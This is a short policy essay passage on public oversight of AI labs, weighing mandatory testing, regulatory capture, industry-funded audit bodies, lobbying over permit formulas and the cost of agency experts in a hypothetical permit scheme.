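Some people want the government to have more influence over the labs than this, because a lab's decisions can endanger people who never agreed to the risk and have no vote on its board. Anthropic itself supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The risk to the public is a strong argument for letting elected governments stop dangerous work, but not for giving officials a hidden way to make other demands. Public control can work well, as it did in the WLBT case, where viewers relied on a published standard and an independent court overruled the FCC.

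Labs could also gain influence over the officials who allocate permits, because the government relies on them for technical knowledge and its experts may hope to work for them later. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the White House framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. Google has proposed that an industry-backed body under federal oversight verify voluntary safety audits. This body could bring in expertise the government lacks, but the companies would help pay for their own supervision.

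Even if Congress set the shares by formula, the labs would lobby it during the drafting, as oil refiners did over import quotas. A badly drafted formula could favour the labs for years. Publishing the data behind each share would help newcomers contest it. The agency also needs enough experts of its own to check what the labs tell it. Two hundred specialists at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, or 0.2% of the annual rent on the invented country's permits.
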